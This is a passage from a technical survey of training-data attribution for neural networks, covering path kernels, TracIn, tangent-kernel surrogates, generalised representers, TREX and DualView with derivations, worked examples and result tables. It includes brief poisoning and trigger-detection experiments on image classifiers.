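Calling the values a decomposition therefore defends the method's arithmetic better than its recommended uses. When Yeh and colleagues suggested removing four mislabelled photographs because the network confused antelopes with deer, they were predicting how a retrained network would behave, and that prediction needs testing even if the values are a decomposition. A user can still treat the top examples as possible causes of the error, look for a shared fault, and retrain several times with and without the whole group. Pezeshkpour and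 colleagues' results suggest that the group may need hundreds of examples before the output changes much.

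## 2020 to 2024: from the last layer to the whole network

Representer point selection treats a network's features as fixed, so its shares leave out each training example's effect on the earlier layers. We can include those layers by tracking the output as the network trains. Each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by a sum of contributions, one per training example, and each contribution changes the output slightly. Adding up these output changes over all of training gives a sum over training examples that covers every parameter.

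### The path kernel

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived this sum for any differentiable model. Let $f_w(x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $w$, and let the training loss be the sum of the losses on the examples. If the steps are very small, the parameters follow a smooth curve, and they move at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i'\, \nabla_w f_w(x_i).$$

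By the chain rule, the output for an input $x$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f_w(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i'\, k_t(x_i, x), \qquad k_t(x_i, x) = \nabla_w f_w(x_i)^\top \nabla_w f_w(x).$$

The inner product $k_t$ is the neural tangent kernel at time $t$, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018 to study very wide networks. It is large when a change to the parameters that raises one of the two outputs also raises the other. Integrating over training, from time 0 to time $T$, gives

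$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \int_0^T \left(-L_i'\right) k_t(x_i, x)\, dt.$$

The first term is the output of the untrained network, and each integral is one training example's contribution to the change in output during training. The derivation doesn't require a regularization penalty or a stationary point, so the sum holds at whatever point training stops.

The tangent kernel is a sum of one term per layer. The gradient of a logit with respect to its row of the last layer is the feature vector, so the last layer's term is $\mathbf{f}_i^\top \mathbf{f}_t$, the similarity that representer points use. For the two-layer network $f(x) = uvx$, where $ux$ is the feature and $v$ is the last layer, the tangent kernel is $(u^2 + v^2)\,x x'$. The last layer contributes $u^2 x x'$ and the first contributes $v^2 x x'$, so if $u = v$, the last layer accounts for only half of the similarity.

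The representer theorem depends on a penalty, but a penalty complicates this sum. Domingos puts the penalty's effect outside the sum, together with $f_0(x)$. In the toy model with ten examples, the slopes of the loss and the penalty at the stationary point are $-0.36$ and $+0.36$. The examples therefore keep adding 0.36 to the output per unit of time while the penalty subtracts the same amount. As long as training continues, the examples' shares grow, even though the model has stopped changing.

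If the features stay fixed, we can avoid this by applying weight decay to each example's past contributions too. The contributions then fade at the rate $2\lambda$. Near a stationary point of the average loss plus penalty, the total that remains for example $i$ approaches its representer value, $-L_i'\,k(x_i, x)/(2\lambda n)$. In the toy model, the remaining contributions of the ten examples sum to $0.36/0.5 = 0.72$, which is the whole output.

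### Weights that depend on the input

To make his sum look like a kernel machine, Domingos writes each training example's share as a weight times a similarity. The similarity is the path kernel, the integral of $k_t(x_i, x)$ over training. The weight is the average of $-L_i'$ over training, with each moment counted in proportion to $k_t(x_i, x)$, so it depends on $x$, the input being explained.

Suppose training lasts one unit of time and a training example has a slope of $-1$ in the first half and $-0.1$ in the second. Input A has a tangent similarity of 1 to the example in the first half and 0 in the second, and input B has the reverse. The path kernel is 0.5 for both inputs, but the example's weight is 1 for A and 0.1 for B, so its share is 0.5 for A and 0.05 for B. A single weight would give the example the same share for both inputs, because their path kernels are equal.

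Domingos acknowledges that typical kernel machines have fixed weights and a constant bias, whereas here both the weights and the bias $f_0(x)$ vary with the input. He also gives a version with the slope inside the integral, which makes every weight $-1$. The similarity then contains the slope of the loss for the training example but not for the test input, so it changes if we swap the two. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, object to this asymmetry in a related 2021 proposal by Chen, Huang and colleagues, which put the size of the slope inside the integral.

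Domingos's theorem does not support the conclusion he drew from it. He described kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data" and doubted that deep learning works by discovering new representations. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), a discussion of Domingos's result, notes that people usually choose a kernel by hand before fitting. But computing the path kernel requires training the network first, and the kernel depends on all the training examples through the path they produced. Changes in the tangent kernel during training are one way learned features appear in the formula. The derivation also works for every differentiable model, so it does not distinguish models that learn useful features from those that do not.

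### Exact sums for finite steps

Real training takes steps of finite size, and the tangent kernel changes during each step. Suppose $f(x) = uvx$ starts with $u = v = 0.5$ and is trained on one example with input 1 and target 1, using half the squared error as the loss. The output is 0.25 and the slope of the loss is $-0.75$. A step of size 0.5 raises both parameters to 0.6875 and the output to 0.473, an increase of 0.223. The tangent kernel at the start of the step is 0.5, so the predicted increase is only $0.5 \times 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.188$.

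Bell and colleagues remove this error by treating the two gradients differently. They keep the training example's gradient at its value at the start of the step, since that is the gradient the step used. They average the test input's gradient along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. In the example, each entry of the averaged gradient is 0.594 instead of 0.5, and the predicted increase is exactly 0.223. For $N$ steps of size $\varepsilon$, the full sum is

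$$f_N(x) = f_0(x) - \varepsilon \sum_{s=0}^{N-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{i,s}'\, \nabla f_{w_s}(x_i)^\top \int_0^1 \nabla f_{w_s + r(w_{s+1} - w_s)}(x)\, dr.$$

For training on small batches, the inner sum includes only the examples in the current batch.

They checked the formula on a small network that sorted points in 100 dimensions into three classes. With 100 evaluations of the test gradient per step, the sum reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision. They also tested it on a convolutional network for handwritten digits, saving the network after every training step. One evaluation per step, which is equivalent to the earlier approximation, matched the outputs poorly, while 200 matched them closely. The exact sum therefore takes far more storage and computation than representer values.

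The sum contains a separate set of weights for each step, so it is a collection of kernel machines. Bell and colleagues prove that it reduces to a single kernel machine if the slope of each example's loss stays the same throughout training. For cross-entropy, they meet this condition by treating the log-softmax as part of the network. The network then outputs log-probabilities, and the loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its slope is always $-1$. They point out that the reduction fails for squared error, and for cross-entropy if the log-softmax is treated as part of the loss.

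This rearrangement moves the difference between label and predicted probability from the weight into the gradients that make up the kernel, without changing any example's share of a log-probability. All examples then have equal weight, so only the similarity distinguishes them. For the single kernel to be symmetric, each input must also be marked as a training or test input, because the two kinds use different gradients, and the same photograph therefore has one feature vector as a training input and another as a test input.

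The bias is constant only if the untrained network gives every input the same output. Bell and colleagues ensure this by starting the last layer at zero. If training starts from a network that already makes useful predictions, $f_0(x)$ includes the effect of earlier training, and the sum accounts only for the later change.

There can also be more than one exact way to divide an output among the training examples. Suppose the output for a test input is $uv$, and in one step one training example raises $u$ from 1 to 2 while another raises $v$ from 1 to 2. The output rises from 1 to 4. Changing both parameters together along a straight line attributes 1.5 of the increase to each example. Changing $u$ first and then $v$ attributes 1 to the first example and 2 to the second. Bell and colleagues note that changing the parameters one at a time is as valid as following the straight line and gives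 the same outputs.

Bell and colleagues found that, in their three-class network, a training example's kernel value was not proportional to its closeness to the test point. Some examples near the class boundaries had somewhat larger values than the rest of their class. The researchers concluded that most contributions reflect an overall change in the network's internal representation. If this holds for larger networks, the few examples with the largest contributions may explain little about how the output arose.

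### TracIn

TracIn, which did better than representer points at finding wrong labels, applies the same idea to the loss on a test input. Its ideal version assumes that each training step uses one example. Garima and colleagues credit that example with the fall in test loss during the step, so the credits add up exactly to the total fall during training. They call examples with positive credit proponents and those with negative credit opponents.

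The ideal credits depend on the order of training. Suppose a model with one parameter trains on several copies of an example, and each step halves the distance to the target. If the squared error starts at 1, the first copy lowers it to 0.25 and gets a credit of 0.75. The second copy gets 0.19 and the fifth gets 0.003. These credits correctly record how much each step lowered the error, but they do not measure the effect of removing a copy. Without the first copy, the second would have lowered the error by 0.75 instead of 0.19.

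Computing the ideal credits would require knowing the test input during training. Garima and colleagues therefore approximate the change in each step by an inner product of gradients and use only a few saved versions of the network, called checkpoints:

$$\sum_{c} \eta_c\, \nabla L_i(w_c)^\top \nabla L_x(w_c) = \sum_{c} \eta_c\, L_i'\, L_x'\, k_c(x_i, x).$$

Here $L_x$ is the test loss, $w_c$ are the parameters at checkpoint $c$, and $\eta_c$ is the step size. The right-hand side is a coarse version of the path sum, multiplied by the slope of the test loss, $L_x'$. To explain the output instead of the loss, we drop $L_x'$ and reverse the sign.

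The formula treats each example as if training had used it once between neighbouring checkpoints, always at the saved parameters. Garima and colleagues consider this in a sense an improvement on the ideal version, because it ignores the order of the examples. They tested the inner-product approximation on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, where it correlated at 0.978 with the actual changes in test loss at individual steps. They used lower learning rates and larger batches than usual to reduce noise, so the result supports the approximation for a small network trained smoothly.

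The choice of checkpoints matters because gradients become small once the loss flattens. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the sum over all steps than the last checkpoint did. The errors found also depended on the checkpoint. In the CIFAR-10 test with wrong labels, the top tenth of the ranking included more mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks at the 150th.

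### Kernel models of a trained network

It is also possible to use all the layers without following training at all. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, compute a tangent kernel from the trained network and fit a surrogate that is linear in the similarities to the $n$ training examples. They fit it to the labels the network was trained on, not to the network's outputs. Example $i$'s share of the surrogate's logit for class $c$ is

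$$W_{ci}\, k(x_i, x) + \frac{b_c}{n},$$

where $W_{ci}$ is its training weight and $b_c$ is a bias, which they divide equally among the examples to make the shares add up.

The full tangent kernel compares every pair of classes as well as every pair of inputs. For 50,000 images and ten classes, its Gram matrix would have 500,000 rows and columns. Engel and colleagues add up the inner products for matching classes and divide by the lengths of the gradients, so that two identical inputs have a similarity of 1. Computing this kernel for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 389 hours. Randomly compressing each gradient to 10,240 numbers reduced the time to about an hour.

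Their main measure of fidelity is Kendall's $\tau$. For each pair of test inputs, they check whether the network and the surrogate agree on which input gets the higher probability for its correct class. Kendall's $\tau$ is the proportion of pairs on which the two models agree minus the proportion on which they disagree, so 0.776 means agreement on about 89% of pairs. They also compare the models' accuracies and measure how often both make the same errors. The table gives results for the ResNet-18 and for BERT networks that judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

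| Kernel | ResNet-18: $\tau$ | Shared errors | BERT: $\tau$ | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel, normalised | 0.776 | 0.75 | 0.809 | 0.67 |
| Tangent kernel, not normalised | 0.658 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Features from several layers | 0.768 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Last-layer features | 0.630 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

All these surrogates came within 0.6 percentage points of the network's accuracy, so accuracy could not distinguish them. By Kendall's $\tau$, the normalised tangent kernel was the most faithful for both networks. But the last-layer surrogate shared the most errors with BERT, so the ranking depends on which aspect of the network the surrogate should reproduce. Without normalisation, the tangent kernel did about as well as the last layer on $\tau$, so the normalised kernel's advantage does not come from the additional layers alone.

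Even a $\tau$ of 1 would mean only that one model's probabilities are an increasing function of the other's, so the shares would still be those of the surrogate.

One test gives clearer evidence that the last layer can miss something important. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images a single wrong label, so that the network learned to associate the square with that label. They flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images had the square. With the tangent kernels, this filter caught essentially all the marked test images and almost never flagged an unmarked one. Features from several layers did nearly as well, but last-layer features failed. The paper reports a precision of 1.65% and a recall of 50.61% for last-layer features, but the two figures are probably swapped, because equal numbers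 of marked and unmarked images cannot produce that combination. The filter used only similarities, so it did not test the training weights.

Engel and colleagues never saw a few training examples dominate a prediction. Even the examples with the largest shares contributed little compared with the rest of the training set. The researchers attribute this to the normalisation, and warn that showing only the top images, without the whole distribution of shares, could mislead people.

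### Axioms for the form of a share

The methods so far start from a model or its training and derive shares from it. In their paper on generalised representers, Tsai and colleagues start from properties that shares ought to have. Write $\phi(i \to x)$ for the share of training example $i$ in the output at $x$. They propose six axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares of all training examples add up to the output.
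- **Self-explanation:** an example with no share in its own output has no share in any output.
- **Symmetric zero:** take two examples that each have a non-zero share in their own output. If one has no share in the other's output, the reverse is also true.
- **Symmetric cycle:** go round any closed loop of training examples and multiply the shares of each example in the next one's output. Going round the other way gives the same product.
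- **Continuity:** a tiny change to the test input changes the shares only slightly.
- **Irreducibility:** for any group of training examples, the table of their shares in each other's outputs has a non-negative determinant.

According to their theorem, the last five axioms hold exactly when

$$\phi(i \to x) = \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x)$$

for some training weights $\alpha_i$ and some continuous kernel $k$. The efficiency axiom plays no part in this result.

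The proof relies mainly on the symmetric-cycle axiom. If shares have this form, then $\phi(i \to j)/\phi(j \to i) = \alpha_i/\alpha_j$, because the similarity cancels. The proof sets one example's weight to 1 and uses these ratios of shares to find the other weights. Suppose the ratio is 2 for examples 1 and 2, and 3 for examples 2 and 3. With $\alpha_3 = 1$, we get $\alpha_2 = 3$ and $\alpha_1 = 6$. The ratio for examples 1 and 3 must then be 6, or the two routes from example 1 to example 3 would give different weights. The cycle axiom requires all routes to give the same weights. Dividing each share by its weight then leaves a symmetric similarity.

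Of the other axioms, self-explanation and symmetric zero cover the case where a share is zero and the ratios do not exist. Continuity and irreducibility are there to make the symmetric similarity a kernel.

### A reason or a restatement?

An axiom supports a conclusion best when people would accept it before knowing what it implies. Efficiency is such an axiom, since anyone dividing up a total wants the parts to add up to it. The cycle axiom is less intuitive. Tsai and colleagues compare it to a conservation law, in which the flow of explanation around a loop is the same in both directions, but they do not explain why anyone should care about the product of one example's share in a second example's output and the second's share in a third's.

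The axiom is better understood as a restatement of the form it leads to. Matrix theorists have long known this equivalence. *Skew-signings of positive weighted digraphs* (2016) states as a theorem that a square table satisfies a condition of this kind exactly when rescaling its rows and columns can make it symmetric. The condition is also very restrictive, and a table of shares drawn up on other grounds would almost never satisfy it. *On the spectral radius properties of a key matrix* (2023) notes that for tables with three rows and columns, arbitrarily small changes can break it.

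TracIn generally violates the axiom. Its score at each checkpoint is a weight times a kernel, but both change between checkpoints, so the sum over checkpoints usually can't be written as a single weight times a single kernel. Tsai and colleagues call TracIn an extension of their framework to several kernels. The exact path sum breaks the axiom in the same way even though it records what each example did in training, which is a good reason not to treat the axiom as a requirement for a sound explanation.

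The theorem's five axioms also do not separate shares from removal effects, because in kernel ridge regression the exact removal effect is also a weight times a kernel. In the earlier two-point example, the shares of the test output were 0.8 and $-0.3$, while the removal effects, measured as the output with the example minus the output without it, were 0.70 and $-0.033$. The removal effects equal $2.67 \times 0.2625$ and $-2.67 \times 0.0125$, where the second factors are values of a kernel that accounts for the other training points. Only efficiency rules out the removal effects, since they add up to 0.67 and the output is 0.5.

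The irreducibility axiom also has a flaw as written. For a single example, it requires the example's share in its own output to be non-negative, which rules out negative weights unless the example's similarity to itself is zero. The theorem allows any weights, and representer points need negative ones. In the two-example network used to illustrate the 2018 method, the second example has a weight of $-1$ and a share of $-1$ in its own logit. Applying the determinant condition to the similarities instead of the shares would fix this, but it would assume even more of the conclusion.

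### When the shares add up

Shares of the form $\alpha_i k(x_i, x)$ add up to the output for every input only if the model is a weighted sum of the functions $k(x_i, \cdot)$. Under a linear kernel with one-dimensional inputs, for example, every such sum is a straight line through the origin, so no weights can reproduce a model that outputs $x^2$. With a Gaussian kernel and distinct training inputs, we can choose weights that match the model at every training point, but the sum can still differ from the model's output at every other input.

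Tsai and colleagues write that models typically meet this condition. It usually holds for the last layer, but there is no general reason to expect it to hold for a tangent kernel. When it fails, they propose choosing the sum closest to the model, which means fitting a surrogate.

Their own surrogate for the tangent kernel is a linear approximation of the network around its trained parameters $\theta$. It includes a term, $f_\theta(x) - \nabla f_\theta(x)^\top \theta$, that is not attributed to any training example. This term can be as large in magnitude as the network's output. For $f(x) = uvx$ with parameters $u$ and $v$, the gradient times the parameters is $2uvx$, so the unattributed term is $-uvx$.

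### Three kinds of weight and three kernels

The theorem leaves open which weights and which kernel to use. Tsai and colleagues consider three ways of finding the weights:

- The **surrogate derivative** is the weight from a penalised copy of the network, as in the 2018 method, but with any kernel.
- The **target derivative** is the negative slope of the training loss at the network's own output. It requires no surrogate.
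- **Tracking** adds up the negative slope of the loss, times the step size, over all the training steps that used the example (in batches, divided by the batch size).

They combine these with three kernels: the inner product of last-layer features, the tangent kernel, and the influence kernel $\nabla f(x_i)^\top H^{-1} \nabla f(x)$. The table shows how existing methods fit among these combinations.

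| Method | Weight | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Representer points | Surrogate derivative | Last-layer features |
| Influence functions | Target derivative | Influence kernel |
| TracIn | Target derivative at each checkpoint | Tangent kernel at each checkpoint |
| New methods | Tracking | Tangent or influence kernel of the trained network |

Like TracIn, tracking can still identify a wrong label that the network has memorised by the end of training. The new methods combine the tracked weights with a kernel from the end of training, whereas the path sum multiplies each slope by the similarity at that point in training. In the experiments, the slopes come from the network's own training rather than from fitting a surrogate. The methods therefore give up efficiency in practice, meaning that their values do not generally add up to the network's output.

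### Deletion experiments

Tsai and colleagues compared the methods by removing training examples and retraining. For each test input, they removed up to 10% of the training set, in steps of 2%, starting with the examples that had the most negative values. They averaged the rise in the model's prediction score over the amounts removed. A higher result means the method identified a group of examples that held the score down. It does not show that the method's values predict the effect of removing a single example.

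All four tasks had two classes: the digits 1 and 5, aeroplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, toxic and non-toxic comments, and world and sports news.

| Task | Representer points | Influence functions | TracIn | Tracking, last layer | Tracking, tangent kernel | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 2.51 | 2.56 | 4.20 | 3.44 | 3.52 | −0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.65 | 3.02 | 2.84 | 2.26 | 3.26 | 0.14 |
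| Toxicity | 0.37 | 0.26 | 1.59 | 1.34 | 2.08 | 0.15 |
| AG News | 0.86 | 0.75 | 2.18 | 2.14 | 2.56 | 0.19 |

Tracking with the tangent kernel did about twice as well as representer points on CIFAR-10 and more than five times as well on Toxicity. Tracking with the influence kernel did slightly better still on CIFAR-10, scoring 3.46. Influence functions were at a disadvantage on the two text tasks because they used only the last layer.

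The new method uses different weights as well as including the earlier layers, so the layers can't be credited with the whole improvement. On Toxicity, tracking alone raises the result from 0.37 to 1.34 with the same last-layer kernel, and switching to the tangent kernel adds another 0.74. On the digits, tracking accounts for nearly all of the gain. On CIFAR-10, whichever of the weights and the kernel we change second appears to matter more. With surrogate weights, the tangent kernel scored 2.27 on CIFAR-10 but only 1.88 on the digits, lower than representer points, so covering the whole network does not guarantee a better ranking.

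Random removal is also too weak a baseline. In a two-class task, the most negative representer values nearly always belong to examples of the other class. Removing 10% of the training set from one class takes away a fifth of that class, which could raise the score for the remaining class no matter which examples are removed. Removing random examples of the other class would have been a better baseline. Comparing the methods with each other is more informative, but tangent similarities can be negative, so the methods may also differ in how many examples they remove from each class.

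The networks were small, with three convolutional layers each. Those for the image tasks had about 95,000 parameters, and those for the text tasks had about 1.6 million, over 90% of them in the table that turns words into vectors. The training sets had 10,000 to 12,000 examples. This small scale reflects how much retraining the test required, about 11,000 rounds for the image experiments alone. Even at this scale, Tsai and colleagues could not combine the tangent kernel with surrogate weights for text, because they would have had to store one gradient per training example, or about 19 billion numbers in total.

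## 2020 to 2025: surrogates in which few training examples carry weight

Representer point selection gives a value to every training example. Under cross-entropy loss, almost none of the examples' weights are exactly zero, so one CIFAR-10 logit becomes a sum of 50,000 terms. If the ten largest terms add up to only 2% of the logit, looking at them explains little of it. Iwata and Yoshikawa wrote in 2021 that this makes such explanations too hard to interpret. One possible remedy comes from support vector machines, whose hinge loss gives zero weight to every example well outside the margin.

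### A kernel made from decision trees

*TREX* used this idea to explain tree ensembles. A decision tree sends an input through yes-or-no splits to a leaf, which holds a number, and the ensemble adds the numbers from all its trees. The ensemble's output changes in jumps, so the 2018 derivation, which sets a gradient to zero, does not apply.

The method therefore builds a kernel from the trees. An input's feature vector has one entry for each leaf in the ensemble, equal to the leaf's value if the input reaches that leaf and zero otherwise. The similarity of two inputs is the sum of the squared values of the leaves they share. For example, if an input reaches leaves with values 5 and 3.8 in an ensemble of two trees, the output is 8.8. The input's similarity to another that reaches both leaves is $25 + 14.44 = 39.44$, and its similarity to one that shares only the first leaf is 25.

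*TREX* then fits a surrogate on these features, either a logistic regression or a support vector machine. The targets are the classes $\hat y_i = \pm 1$ that the ensemble predicts for its training examples, not their labels. The fit gives each example a weight $\alpha_i$ between zero and a fixed cap, and the example contributes $\alpha_i \hat y_i\, k(x_i, x)$ to the surrogate's output. With the support vector machine, most weights are zero.

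The main result comes from a data-cleaning experiment in which Brophy and Lowd, who developed the method, flipped 40% of the training labels in four datasets, the largest a census with about 300,000 records. They then checked and corrected the examples in order of weight and retrained the ensemble. On every dataset, and for every amount of data checked, both versions of *TREX* led to the highest test accuracy. Several rival methods did worse than checking examples in random order.

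*TREX* also did better than ranking examples by the ensemble's own training loss, which is surprising because the surrogate does not use the labels. One possible reason is that a wrong label does little harm if the ensemble has not learned it, since the predicted class is still correct. If the ensemble has learned the wrong label, the example conflicts with similar examples, which raises its weight, and correcting the label should help more.

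Explanations were also fast. On the census data, fitting the surrogate took about half an hour. Each explanation then took 5 seconds, compared with over eight hours for an influence function adapted to trees.

However, sparsity made the support vector machine unsuitable for the experiment in which the researchers removed the top-ranked examples in steps of 10% and retrained. It had given so many examples a weight of zero that most of its ranking would have been random, so the researchers used only the logistic regression.

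Their best example of an explanation also worked without sparsity, because the many contributing training examples had an obvious feature in common. In a dataset of incomes, they kept 98 records of 17-year-olds and relabelled 83 of them as earning over \$50,000 a year. The ensemble then made the same mistake about a 17-year-old in the test set. A plot of similarities showed a separate cluster containing 97 of the 98 records, and a histogram by age showed that this cluster accounted for the prediction.

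### A support vector machine in place of the last layer

*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* applies the support vector machine to neural networks. The first version, from February 2024, called the method DualView. The 2025 journal version calls it DualDA and uses the name XDA for the part that traces the attribution values back to pixels.

DualView keeps the network's features $\mathbf{f}_i$ and replaces its last layer with a multiclass support vector machine, fitted to the training labels. Let $w_j$ be the row of the new layer for class $j$. The machine minimises

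$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \|w_j\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_{y_i}^\top \mathbf{f}_i - w_j^\top \mathbf{f}_i \geq 1 - \xi_i \ \text{ for every } j \neq y_i,$$

with $\xi_i \geq 0$. The logit of the correct class should lead every other logit by at least 1, and $\xi_i$ is the amount by which example $i$ falls short. The constant $C$ plays the part of $1/(2\lambda n)$ in the earlier formulas, so a large $C$ means a weak penalty.

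To solve the problem, attach a multiplier $\beta_{ij} \geq 0$ to each constraint. These multipliers are the dual variables. Setting the gradient with respect to $w_j$ to zero gives

$$w_j = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_{ij}\, \mathbf{f}_i, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \begin{cases} \sum_{k \neq y_i} \beta_{ik} & \text{if } j = y_i, \\ -\beta_{ij} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Training example $i$ contributes $\alpha_{ij}\, \mathbf{f}_i^\top \mathbf{f}_t$ to logit $j$ of a test input, and these contributions add up exactly to the surrogate's logit. The condition on $\xi_i$ caps the sum of each example's multipliers at $C$.

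A multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality. Suppose a training example of the first class has logits of 3, 1 and 0.5. The correct class leads by 2, which exceeds the required lead of 1, so all of the example's weights are zero. If the logits are instead 1.2, 1 and −1, the lead is only 0.2, which is 0.8 short. Only the constraint for the second class then holds with equality, so the example has a weight of $C$ for the first class, $-C$ for the second and zero for the third. Cross-entropy would give it a negative weight for both wrong classes.

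The journal version shows that the same weights follow from the slope of the hinge loss. DualView is therefore representer point selection with a different loss, and is fitted to the labels rather than to the network's probabilities.

### The argument from the margin

The case for this surrogate rests on a tendency of gradient descent that Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018. If a linear classifier can separate the training classes, gradient descent on the cross-entropy turns its parameters towards the direction with the widest margin. The parameters grow without limit, and their direction converges very slowly.

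Letting the penalty shrink toward zero has a similar effect, and we can track each example's share in a simple case. A model with one parameter $\theta$ is trained on two examples with label 1 and features 1 and 2. Each example's weight is the gap between 1 and its predicted probability, divided by $2\lambda n$.

| $\lambda$ | $\theta$ | Gap, feature 1 | Gap, feature 2 | First example's part of any logit |
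|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.127 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 53% |
| 0.0044 | 3 | 0.047 | 0.0025 | 91% |
| 0.00010 | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.000006 | 99.5% |

As $\lambda$ falls, both gaps shrink, but the gap of the example further from the boundary shrinks much faster. In the limit, only the nearest example carries weight, as in a support vector machine. So if the classes are separable and the penalty is weak enough, the last-layer sum of 2018 becomes sparse by itself.

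This argument requires that the last layer can separate the training classes, that the features stay fixed, and that the loss has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does but squared error does not. Training must also run long enough, or the penalty must be weak enough, for the weights to come close to the limit.

The CIFAR-10 network in the 2024 experiments did not meet the first condition. Even with the largest $C$, the support vector machine classified only 91.5% of the training images correctly, compared with 99.9% for handwritten digits. When classes overlap, the gaps usually approach fixed values as $\lambda$ goes to zero, while the divisor $2\lambda n$ vanishes. The shares then grow without limit and cancel one another, so they do not reduce to a short list of training examples. For such a network, the support vector machine is a convenient surrogate but does not describe what training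 produced.

### Shares and removals under the hinge loss

The hinge loss can make a share equal to a removal effect. Take ten training points with feature 1 and label 1, and minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}w^2 + 10\,C \max(0,\, 1 - w).$$

With $C = 0.05$, the solution is $w = 0.5$. All ten points are inside the margin, so each has the maximum weight of 0.05. Removing one point lowers $w$ by exactly that point's share, to 0.45. Under squared loss and a weak penalty, the share of one of ten identical points was 91 times the effect of removing it.

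With $C = 1$, the solution is $w = 1$ and all ten points are exactly on the margin. Removing up to nine of them leaves $w$ at 1, so each point has a removal effect of zero, but the shares must still add up to 1. Any ten weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 are valid, so the fitting procedure could attribute the whole output to a single copy.

The journal version proves that DualView's values are proportional to influence functions computed on the surrogate, setting aside examples exactly on the margin. The proof takes the Hessian to be the identity matrix, which is correct if no example is on the margin. It treats examples on the margin as a few exceptions, but they can determine the whole solution. When $C$ is large and the classes are separable, every support vector is on the margin. The equivalence is therefore least reliable when the fewest training examples carry weight.

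### From training images to pixels

With a short list of training images, a person must still work out what each one has in common with the test image. A reviewer of the 2018 paper had asked for a heat map of the relevant part of the training image, and XDA provides one.

The method first splits each training example's share of the output by feature. If a training example has features $(2, 1)$ and a weight of 0.5, and the test input has features $(1, 3)$, the share is $0.5 \times (2 + 3) = 2.5$. The first feature accounts for 1 and the second for 1.5. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an existing method for explaining networks, then carries these amounts back through the earlier layers. At each layer, it divides a neuron's amount among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed, keeping the total the same. Running it once for the test image and once for the training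 image gives a heat map for each.

In one example, a network mistook a slanted 9 for a 3. The maps matched the three horizontal strokes of several training 3s to parts of the 9. In another example, the researchers erased parts of a handwritten 2. When only its base was left, the shares of the three leading training images fell sharply, while those of the next two fell less and moved up to second and third place. This suggests the maps can distinguish training images that match different parts of the input. However, the rule for dividing amounts between neurons is a choice, and another rule that preserves the totals would give different maps.

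### The 2024 comparison

The 2024 version compared DualView with representer points, influence functions for the last layer, and the similarity of compressed gradients. The table gives the CIFAR-10 scores, where higher is better.

| Method | Identical class | Identical subclass | Label poisoning | Domain mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualView | 0.868 | 0.486 | 0.826 | 0.430 |
| Representer points | 0.614 | 0.358 | 0.532 | 0.597 |
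| Influence functions | 0.835 | 0.480 | 0.907 | 0.000 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.868 | 0.841 | 0.276 | 0.500 |
| Random | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.030 |

DualView's lead over representer points on the identical class test means little. Its weights for a class are positive only for training examples with that label, so if the features are non-negative, the top example always has that label. Representer points probably score lower because their surrogate copies the network's probabilities. If the network mistakes a training picture of a dog for a cat, the picture can have a positive weight for "cat" despite its label.

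The subclass test is more informative, and there gradient similarity was far ahead of both.

Representer points and DualView each took about 3 milliseconds to explain one CIFAR-10 image, compared with 13 minutes for influence functions. Fitting the surrogate took 42 seconds on a CPU for DualView and 65 seconds on a GPU for representer points. A larger $C$ leaves fewer support vectors but slows fitting, which took two and a half days at the largest value tested. In the journal version, the researchers report that explanations were up to 4.1 million times faster than with the original influence functions and up to 11,000 times faster than with their most efficient approximation.

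### Why the label result does not contradict 2018

In the label poisoning test, the researchers changed 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels and measured how early each method's ranking placed the altered images. Representer points scored 0.532 on this test, where chance is 0.5, and 0.499 on digits with 30% of the labels changed. Yeh and colleagues had used representer points to find wrong labels much better than chance in 2018, and Sui and colleagues later repeated that result with a ResNet.

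The rankings were different. Yeh and colleagues ordered the examples by the size of the training weight. The later test, as the journal version defines it, orders them by each example's value for its own label and its own features. That value multiplies the weight by the squared length of the feature vector, and it keeps the sign. Suppose a copied last layer gives these results for three training images:

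| Image | Network's probability for the label | Copy's probability | Difference | Squared feature length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 900 | 18 |
| Wrong label, learned | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong label, not learned | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.05 | 400 | −20 |

Ranking the labels by the size of the difference places both wrong labels above the correct one, while ranking them by the product places the correct label first and the unlearned wrong label last.

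The models also differed. The 2018 test used a logistic regression fitted to the labels, so a wrong label directly raised that example's weight. A copy of a deep network is fitted only to the network's probabilities. The 2024 comparison did not separate these causes, so the chance-level score is evidence against ranking by self-values from a copied layer, not against ranking by training weights in general. Influence functions found the altered labels best on both datasets, so DualView is not the obvious choice for this task either.

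### Examples that a sparse sum leaves out

Representer points did best on the domain mismatch test. The researchers added a frame and a small square to 30% of the training images of one class, so that the network would associate the marks with that class. They then added the marks to test images of other classes and kept those that the network now misclassified as the marked class. A good method should trace the error to the marked training images. Representer points got a perfect score on digits, while DualView scored 0.758. The CIFAR-10 scores are less reliable because the marks seldom caused misclassification, which left only 72 test images.

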